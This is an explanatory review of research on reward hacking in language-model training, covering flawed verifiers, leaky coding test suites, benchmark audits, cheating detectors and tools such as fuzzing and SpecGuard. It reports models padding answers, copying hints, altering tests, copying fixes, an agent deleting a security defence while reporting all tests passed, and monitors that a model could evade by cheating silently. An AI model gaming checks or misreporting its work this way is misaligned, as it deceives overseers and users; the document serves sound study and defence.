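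With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b = 2, where the gold score is 1. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a d of 2 means choosing among about 147 answers. Choosing among 1,000 lowers the gold score to 0.95, and choosing among 60,000 lowers it to 0.66. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), then falls more gently because log d grows more slowly than d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then found that it still predicted the gold score well at 60,000.

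Larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, were harder to exploit. A larger language model did not exploit them more. For language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. With only two sizes, this is weak evidence against the idea that stronger optimisers exploit a proxy more. The usual penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given distance.

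The gold score is the output of a model, so the experiment measures how far one reward model departs from another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. The small models and the gold model had the same basic design, so they may have shared errors that the gold score could not reveal.

### Seven ways to degrade an exact verifier

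*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score a computer can calculate. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can compute the decision for every one. It can then find each minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features whose values settle the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer would if any feature were removed from the set.

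The model must explain a decision by naming the features behind it. Precision, P, is the share of named features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall, R, is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features form the only minimal reason. An explanation that names only those features scores 1. If it also names five others, its precision falls to 3/8 and it scores 0.55.

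Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven flawed verifiers and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The model's true score on 96 unseen cases was 0.731 before this training. The standard errors are about 0.02, and where two figures are given together, they come from two separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | What is wrong with it | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
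| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Stale policy | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model decides which features the explanation names | 0.865 |
| Coarse taxonomy | Cannot tell similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature as named or not named, at random | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same | 0.641 |
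| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the named features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its answers, because adding features can never make a set less sufficient. It went from naming about five or six features to about eight. In the first run, the verifier gave the final model 0.940 on the unseen cases, although the model's true score was 0.667. The recall-only verifier doesn't penalise extra features either, and it led to the same behaviour. The outcome-only verifier failed because the model nearly always stated the right decision. Its attempts at each task therefore usually earned the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

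The stale and coarse verifiers did little or no harm because they still ranked most explanations correctly. This kind of training compares a model's attempts at the same task with one another, so a verifier that scores them all too low still favours the better attempts.

Random noise at a 15% rate left the model about as bad as the sufficiency verifier did, and below its starting score. This rate is more severe than it sounds, because misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of explanations. But a developer would have noticed the noise more easily, because the noisy verifier's own score ended below the true score, while the sufficiency verifier's score was nearly perfect.

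#### Predicting the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. They could measure this error rate, s, without training a model. Models trained with a verifier that scored too high fell short of models trained on the exact score by roughly 1.81 × s × u, where u is the share of training steps that taught the model anything. For verifiers that scored too low, the shortfall was roughly 0.77 × s × u. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the shortfall is about 0.22 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.09 for those that scored too low.

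They fitted this formula to runs that had already finished, and its constants did not hold when they repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten new runs, but between 0.02 and 0.10 rather than the original 0.22. They ran five preregistered tests of possible explanations for the difference, fixing their predictions and criteria before collecting the data, and none explained it. Verifiers that scored too high still appeared to do more damage per error, though the estimated ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 10.5.

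In the replication, the sufficiency verifier did almost no damage to Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, when the model started with a true score of 0.672. After more initial training raised the starting score to 0.764, the damage rose to 0.087. The model apparently had to be good enough at the task before it could exploit the verifier's flaw, which is relevant to larger systems.

The exact score also has a weakness. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the trained models on real access policies that were not used in training. The padding model still named nearly every relevant feature and many irrelevant ones, yet it had the highest combined score, 0.779, because padding lowers the score only slightly on those policies. The differences between models were within the margin of error, but anyone who looked only at the combined score would have missed the padding.

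### Reward rises while correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that correctness can collapse almost completely when a verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those accepted are wrong, then the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 60% to 70% and q from 30% to 50%. The reward rises, but the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 35%.

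The analysis identifies two forces that change q. The first is that training reinforces wrong accepted answers in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a growing share tends to keep growing. The second depends on what the answers have in common. An update that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may increase the probability of wrong accepted answers even more, or may limit it. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

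They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

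Moya and colleagues prove that better monitoring of the same reward could not have revealed this, because the prompts, answers, verdicts and model weights recorded during training would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other knowledge of what a correct answer is. A person who knows the replacement rules could spot the copied hints at once, but only by using information that the verifier did not supply.

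Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers to see whether they are actually correct. Training then makes the wrong answers found by the audits less likely, but leaves out any part of that change that would slow the growth in acceptance. If acceptance keeps growing while wrong accepted answers become rarer, correct answers must become more common. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% of test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when a random quarter were audited.

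The result from auditing a quarter of the answers is more useful, because a developer who could audit every answer could train on the audits instead. Both results come from a task built to be hackable. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were hacks, and their audits contained no mistakes. The experiment shows that reward can rise to nearly 100% while correctness falls almost to zero, but it does not show how often this happens with ordinary tasks and verifiers.

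### A leaky test suite that did little damage

The best evidence for ordinary programming tests is a preregistered experiment in Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and another on the added tests, using the same 250 problems and settings. The main experiment used a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang then scored all the models on 292 problems they had not trained on, using the larger kind of test suite.

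The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and about 15% of the programs rewarded under them failed the further tests. Models trained on the larger suite still ended only 0.20 points ahead on the new problems, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any gap under 1.5 points as acceptably small.

That margin was generous, because training improved the models by only about 2 points on average. A gap just under 1.5 points would have cancelled most of that improvement. The bound of 0.75 is more reassuring, but it still allows a loss of roughly a third of the improvement.

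The further tests also make mistakes, which complicates the comparison. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed these tests in the main experiment and judged that about 48% were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The figure was 69% under an earlier version of the review rules, but fell as Zhang recognised more kinds of faulty test. The figures for two other small models were 45% and 63%.

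Training gave the models an incentive to write wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups of attempts where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the further tests, so training rewarded only wrong programs by that standard. Even so, the share of rewarded programs that failed the further tests did not grow over 400 steps. Zhang then trained two of the models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although for one of them the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

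The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, which suggests that training with the weak tests failed to correct existing mistakes but did not introduce new ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the further ones. This measure predicted the share of each problem's rewards that later went to such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

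### Random and systematic errors

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Training compares attempts with one another, so only the difference of 0.7 matters. A perfect verifier would give a difference of 1. The noise therefore weakens the signal to 70% of its strength without changing its average direction. In general the signal has strength

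J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate,

where a false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. When J is zero the reward carries no information, and when it is negative the verifier favours wrong answers.

A systematic error can do more harm than random errors, even at a much lower rate. Suppose a model solves 60% of its tasks, and the verifier judges correctly except that it accepts anything containing a certain word, which appears in 1% of answers. The false positive rate is about 1%. But answers with the word always get a reward of 1, while the others get 0.6 on average, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, correctness no longer affects the reward.

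Gupta and Joshi summarise controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues that closely resemble this example. On arithmetic tasks, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it, because the advantage was too small. In another study in the review, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

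There is also evidence that random errors mostly slow learning, but it is less consistent. In a study by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems when the verdicts on 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% when none were. At 50%, where J is zero, it did not learn. These results fit the theory well, but in the same study Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of this to the training set-up, including a fixed number of steps, because a model that learns more slowly will have learned less when training stops.

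A delay cannot explain the noise results of Arunkumar and colleagues, because their model ended below its starting score. Their noise altered the list of features that went into the precision and recall formula, rather than simply reversing verdicts, and errors that are random at that stage need not average out in the final score. The optimiser also mattered, since the same 15% noise reduced the true score to 0.083 in an earlier version that did not limit the size of each update.

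Zhang's result is the opposite exception, because the models did not learn to exploit systematic errors. The errors were systematic because a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, but the models probably didn't exploit them because they had little in common. Padding works on every access decision, and a word that triggers acceptance works on every question, but a bug that the tests miss on one problem usually doesn't help on the next. For the weakest problem in Zhang's experiment, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so there was no single program for training to converge on.

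Gupta and Joshi account for such cases by calling a systematic false positive exploitable only when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This definition fits the data, but it explains little if researchers classify an error only after seeing whether a model learned it. Egashira and colleagues come closer to a prediction. In their tasks, the loss of accuracy tracked the advantage a trigger gave multiplied by how often the untrained model produced it. Developers could estimate both factors in advance, but only for triggers they already knew about.

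### Correcting for noise

If errors are random and developers know their rates, they can adjust the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − false positive rate) / J.

With the 10% and 20% error rates above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets about −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But when J is small, dividing by it magnifies chance variation.

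The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. An accepted answer gets a weight equal to that rate, here 0.2, and a rejected answer gets the rate minus 1, here −0.8. The average weight is then 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average training pushes only against wrong answers.

Rule-based checkers often reject a correct answer because of its format. To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six sets of mathematics problems.

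| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with second opinions | Second opinions and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

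The correction improved results by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain rule-based checker. Using the second opinions directly as rewards lowered accuracy for three of the four models, perhaps because the small language model also accepted some wrong answers. Training on a language-model judge alone gave worse results than the rule-based checker every time, and it left the Llama model worse than before training.

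In a harder test, Cai and colleagues set the false negative rate to 5% for some formats and 45% for others, with a false positive rate of 20%. Training without a correction reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%, even though both assume constant error rates.

Some of that large gain may be unrelated to error rates. The standard training method rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which would cancel any correction applied beforehand. Cai and colleagues therefore inserted their corrected values after that step, which changes how strongly each answer affects the model. A comparison run with the same change but no correction would show how much of the gain comes from the change alone.

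The test also had no false positive that a model could learn to trigger, because the verifier's false positives depended on a hash of the whole answer, which the model had no practical way to predict. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploitable false positive. They also report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the answer key contained wrong answers that the model tended to give. A correction based on average error rates cannot identify which accepted answers are wrong, but the audits in Moya and colleagues' experiment could.

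### From small models to larger systems

The models in these experiments have between half a billion and 8 billion parameters, and several of the runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Experiments this small are good for establishing causes because researchers can change only the verifier and repeat the run, which few could afford to do with the largest models. If two runs differ only in the verifier and one produces padding, the verifier is almost certainly responsible.

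These experiments are a poor guide to how often larger systems will exploit their verifiers, because greater capability could make exploitation more or less common. The sufficiency verifier began to harm Phi-3.5-mini's performance only after the model had improved at the task, which suggests that stronger models will find flaws that weaker ones miss. But stronger models can also earn more reward without exploiting the verifier, and GPT-5 listed trains by name less often than the smallest model in its family. Zhang found no growth in models that may have been too weak to discover a general way of passing tests, and makes no claim about larger ones.

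Synthetic tasks introduce a different bias. Researchers can calculate the true score only for tasks with a precise definition of success, such as replacing digits or explaining access rules, and they often plant the flaw themselves. Developers whose goal is harder to define have no true score they can use to detect a flaw.

The choice of model can matter as much as its size. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In one of them, researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the problems. Researchers who tested only that model could have concluded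 that a verifier with no information is almost as good as a perfect one.

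## Audits of the tests that train and grade coding agents

Developers who train coding agents on large collections of test suites usually don't know what is wrong with the tests, unlike researchers who plant a flaw in a verifier. In 2026 several teams inspected such suites to find out. Many of the tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen developers turn these changes into tasks. They take a change that fixed a reported problem and separate the fix from the tests that came with it. The agent receives the report and the old code, and its repair counts as correct if it passes the tests. The developers keep a task only if its tests fail on the old code and pass on the original fix.

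This requirement shows only that the tests can tell one bad program from one good one, so they may still reject other good repairs or accept bad ones. The Qwen Team found a task whose whole description was "do-while loop", although its tests also checked an unrelated operator. Tests for another task required a message to match the original programmer's wording, including a typo. Both sets of tests would reject correct work. In a third task, a physics package failed to load when an optional component was missing, but the tests checked unrelated calculations, so an agent could pass them without fixing the problem.

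### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 coding tasks from Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular implementation details. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the task description did not mention. The other seven had various other flaws.

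One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description. A correct fix that used any other name would fail with an import error.

The 82 flawed tasks are 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI audited and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the audited tasks because a model often failed them, so such flaws are probably less common in the rest. This selection also tended to exclude tasks whose tests accept wrong repairs, because those tasks are easier to pass. The audit therefore provides good evidence about tests that reject correct work but very little about tests that accept wrong work.

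Strict tests can also reward a model for remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Under such a test, a model that has seen the original fix can beat a better programmer who has not. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. The published examples are persuasive whatever the motive, because anyone can compare the descriptions with the tests.

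OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and the researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

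This audit did look for tests that accept incomplete work. The agent-assisted review flagged such tests in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers flagged them in 9.4%, the largest difference between the two reviews. These tests are harder to spot than tests that reject correct work, because an undeserved pass looks like any other pass and leaves no failed attempt for someone to investigate.

OpenAI's figures also imply that models were passing many broken tasks. The highest pass rate was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. If only 200 were broken, the minimum is 56. Weak tests cannot explain all of these passes, because the engineers attributed only about 69 broken tasks mainly to weak tests, and the other review only about 30. Models may also have guessed some of the unstated requirements or copied solutions.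 The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Counting shortcuts

A copied repair can be good code, so no test of the finished program will detect the copying. The Qwen Team therefore used an automated review to examine how a Qwen-Turbo model arrived at its solutions to its training tasks, looking for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and blocked internet access for tasks that did not need it. Overall, 60.0% of the model's attempts passed.

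| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a ready-made fix | 4.3% | 72.3% | 5% |
| Looking up information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% | 7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | 20% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% | 8% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | 26% |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% | 3% |
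| Altering the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% | 6% |

Retrieving a ready-made fix was the only behaviour with a clearly higher pass rate. The Qwen Team infer that their precautions had reduced the advantage of the behaviours with below-average pass rates. Another explanation is that agents take shortcuts mostly on hard tasks. Suppose honest attempts at hard tasks pass 30% of the time and attempts fitted to the visible tests pass 50%. The shortcut would then add 20 percentage points, but its pass rate would still be below the overall 60%. Training would also have rewarded many such attempts, since about a quarter of all passes involved fitting code to visible tests.

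The frequencies measure suspicious behaviour, some of which was not cheating. Programmers often read a project's history for good reasons. In the Qwen Team's own example of altering tests, the agent had created a new test file, apparently to reproduce a bug.

### Penalising shortcuts

The Qwen Team next added a monitor to training. It records the agent's commands, internet use and edits, and reduces the reward when an attempt matches any pattern on a list of suspicious ones, such as opening the original fix. An AI reviewer periodically reads recent attempts and looks for new shortcuts to add to the list. The table gives averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, and the bottom row is the sum of the two above it.

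| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

*The Verification Horizon* at one point attributes these changes to both the monitor and the filtering of bad tasks, but the comparison is between training with and without the monitor. The overall pass rate was almost 8 points lower with the monitor, so developers looking only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without it. During training without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of passes came from shortcuts, and the clean rate dropped sharply late in the run. Controlled experiments with much smaller models had shown the same divergence between proxy and goal.

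It is hard to tell how much of the 20-point gain in clean passes is honest work, because the same monitor determined both the penalty and which passes counted as clean. A model can reduce its hacked rate by giving up shortcuts or by switching to ones the monitor does not detect, and passes of either kind would count as clean. The lower overall pass rate suggests the model did not replace every shortcut with an undetected one. A reviewer whose judgements had never affected training could check a sample of the clean passes. Even honest passes would be imperfect evidence of skill, since OpenAI found two of the three benchmarks faulty.

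### Whether a fixed reward has to fail

The Qwen Team wants a verifier to be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable verifier is practical to use throughout training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intention its verdicts reflect, and robustness is how reliable those verdicts remain when outputs are unusual or a model is optimising for them. Unit tests scale well and are fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language-model judges can assess more of it, but a model can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale.

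The Qwen Team conclude from this that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve, and that developers must keep changing the verifier. Their experiments with web pages provide some support. When the judge was given only a page's code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. When the judge also operated the page in a browser, the code did not grow in this way, and the models trained with that judge scored higher on test tasks.

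These results show that particular rewards failed, which is weaker than the general claim. The monitoring experiment compared having no monitor with having one that the developers kept updating. It did not include a fixed monitor, so it cannot show that the updates were necessary. *The Verification Horizon* also appeals to Rice's theorem and to the work of Skalse and colleagues. But Rice's theorem applies whether or not anyone is training a model, and Skalse and colleagues did not prove that training will find a policy that exploits the proxy.

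Taken literally, the claim is false. Even a far more capable model could not find a wrong output that meets both the ordering and counting requirements for the sorting program, and Zhang's small models did not exploit their leaky tests more as training continued. The claim is more plausible where a specification omits something users care about and a better model becomes able to exploit the omission, as is probably the case in most software projects.

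Changing the verifier also has risks. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots. If the AI reviewer fails to recognise a shortcut, for example, updating the monitor will leave that shortcut rewarded. Revisions can also make a verifier worse. The Qwen Team's AI evaluator for whole software projects at first sometimes repaired the code before grading it. Clearer instructions improved its agreement with the projects' own tests, but adding more rules after that made most measures of agreement worse.

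### Three results for one model

People who grade an agent must also decide what to do about any cheating they find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) reported this in a post that OpenAI reviewed and approved. R&D World gives the three resulting time-horizon estimates.

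| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | over 270 hours |

The rule for scoring cheating can change the result substantially. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves 4 honestly, passes 8 by cheating and fails 8. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR discards those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The model's 50% time horizon would therefore be below 16 hours under the first two rules and above it under the third.

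The best rule depends on the question. Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to know how long a task they can delegate and expect honest work. But this rule can underestimate an agent's ability, because an agent that cheated might have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts would be reasonable if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but agents may cheat most on tasks they would otherwise fail. Discarding them also removed some of METR's most informative tasks, according to Transformer. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and cheating that it missed counts as success under every rule.

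### Detecting cheating in transcripts

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) studied how well detectors can find cheating in transcripts of agents' work. It used Terminal-Wrench, a collection of transcripts of agents working at a command line, some of them instructed to exploit the task. Terminal-Wrench's creators had tested language-model judges at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest transcripts. The judges caught 82% of the hacks when the transcript included both the instruction to cheat and the agent's reasoning, 62% when it included only the reasoning, and 44% when it included neither.

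Belenky and colleagues trained a much smaller detector, with about 14 million parameters. It caught 83% of hacks at the same rate of false alarms, but only 9% when they removed the agent's reasoning from its input. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. These detectors evidently rely heavily on what agents write about their own actions. If developers penalised a model whenever such a detector flagged it, the model could avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it. The Qwen Team's monitor is less exposed to this problem because it also examines commands, internet use and edited files.

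Even a good detector produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a hack, a detector that catches 83% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean transcripts will flag about 17 hacks and 49 clean transcripts. Developers who penalised every flagged transcript would mostly be penalising honest work.

### Fuzzing a verifier

Developers can also look for faults in verifiers before training begins. Ray (2026) does this with fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many strange inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies the method to verifiers for mathematical answers, tool calls (structured requests to another program) and code. Ray's program starts from tasks with known answers and generates faulty outputs, such as a solution that states two contradictory answers, or code that prints the expected result instead of returning it. It runs each output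 through the verifier and a stricter version. If only the original verifier accepts an output, it may have a bug.

Ray first tried the method on verifiers with deliberate bugs. These verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the stricter versions accepted none. Ray had chosen both the bugs and the faulty outputs that would expose them, so these figures don't measure how often fuzzing detects unknown bugs. The method is more informative about which repairs matter. The buggy code verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Making it ignore printed text reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

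Ray also tested existing open-source tools. Math-verify, a checker for mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 outputs that Ray had labelled wrong. In all ten, the correct value appeared in the text but not in the marked final answer that Ray required. Another developer might reasonably accept these, so whether they are false positives depends on the specification. A second tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them, so its false-positive rate of zero was misleading.

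### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

Faulty tests can cause damage as well as wrong scores. *SPECGUARD* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to preserve a defence against the hijacking of users' login sessions. The researchers had altered a test to contradict this requirement. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all the tests passed.

SpecGuard searches for such contradictions before an agent starts work. A language model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a program in Lean. In a separate step, the model translates the tests into Lean. It then connects the two translations. Lean checks a proof that the intended behaviour fails at least one test, which means that any program that behaves as intended must fail too.

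Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks with tests altered to contradict the task descriptions. The table compares SpecGuard with a language-model judge that had access to the same code and tests. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | SpecGuard | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the contradiction | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Found it and proved it in Lean | 51.1% | – |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
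| Wrongly found no contradiction | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| False alarms on the original tests | 6.0% | 2.3% |

With Claude Fable 5 as the model, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the contradictions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found slightly fewer than the judge did. Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that SpecGuard misses just over a fifth as many contradictions as the judge, but that is because its inconclusive verdicts don't count as misses. If developers let inconclusive tasks through, 43% of the contradictory tasks reach the agent, compared with 39.8% under the judge. If they hold inconclusive tasks back, they stop about 92% of the contradictory tasks, but also about 24% of the unaltered ones.

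A Lean proof shows only that the two translations conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 of the proved cases and found 52 faithful to the original task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. They also examined 99 wrong verdicts and traced none to Lean's proof checking. More than two-thirds came from the step that connects the translations. In the verified distributed systems, too, most of the bugs were in the code around the proved parts.

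The Lean translation can also specify behaviour that the description leaves open. Suppose a task asks for names in alphabetical order without mentioning capital letters. If the Lean version ignores case and a test puts capitalised names first, Lean will correctly prove that the two conflict, even though a program could satisfy both the description and the test. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description did not specify. Biyani and Dvijotham consider the right verdict for these tasks to be "inconclusive", but SpecGuard produced proofs in 32% of its attempts at them.

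Even a perfect version of SpecGuard would miss many of the faults that OpenAI's audits found, because they are not contradictions between a description and its tests. For example, a program can satisfy both the type-hint description and its tests by using the name `get_annotation`. Tests that are too weak don't contradict the description either, because a correct program passes them. Fuzzing is better suited to finding those, so a developer worried about both contradictions and weak tests would need both methods.

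SpecGuard detected nine of 22 real contradictions from GitHub, missed one and was inconclusive on the other twelve. Biyani and Dvijotham found the cases by searching for phrases such as "wrong assertion", so the sample contains only errors that someone had already noticed.

### Keeping the audit independent

Any of these tools becomes a proxy if someone optimises against it. The coding agent cannot learn to satisfy SpecGuard as long as SpecGuard's verdicts do not affect the agent's reward. But if developers trained another model to write tasks that pass SpecGuard, that model could learn to produce the contradictions SpecGuard misses. A developer who repairs a verifier until Ray's program finds nothing has fitted the verifier to that program. Ray recommends repeating the test with new variations, which guards against repairs that work only for particular wordings but does not help with a type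 of bug that nobody included in the test.

The best protection is a check that developers keep out of training and that uses information the verifier lacks, such as a review by engineers who understand the task. It weakens if developers repeatedly use the same review to choose between models, because they then select for whatever the reviewers overlook.

Reviewers also need to check tasks that seem sound. OpenAI's engineers reviewed the 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the filter had flagged, but not the other 445. If one in ten of those were broken, the number of broken tasks would rise by about 44. If reviewers checked 60 of the 445 at random and found them all sound, OpenAI could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged tasks had faults that its reviewers could recognise.

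A random sample cannot reveal faults that reviewers do not recognise, just as coverage-driven verification cannot test a dimension that nobody listed. Reviewers can also miss faults they know to look for. Three experts had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024 to remove overly strict tests and vague descriptions, and the later audit still found 82 flawed tasks. OpenAI does not list memorised solutions among its reasons for the 2024 review. Its staff found them later by questioning the models, because the tests do not show what a model has already seen.
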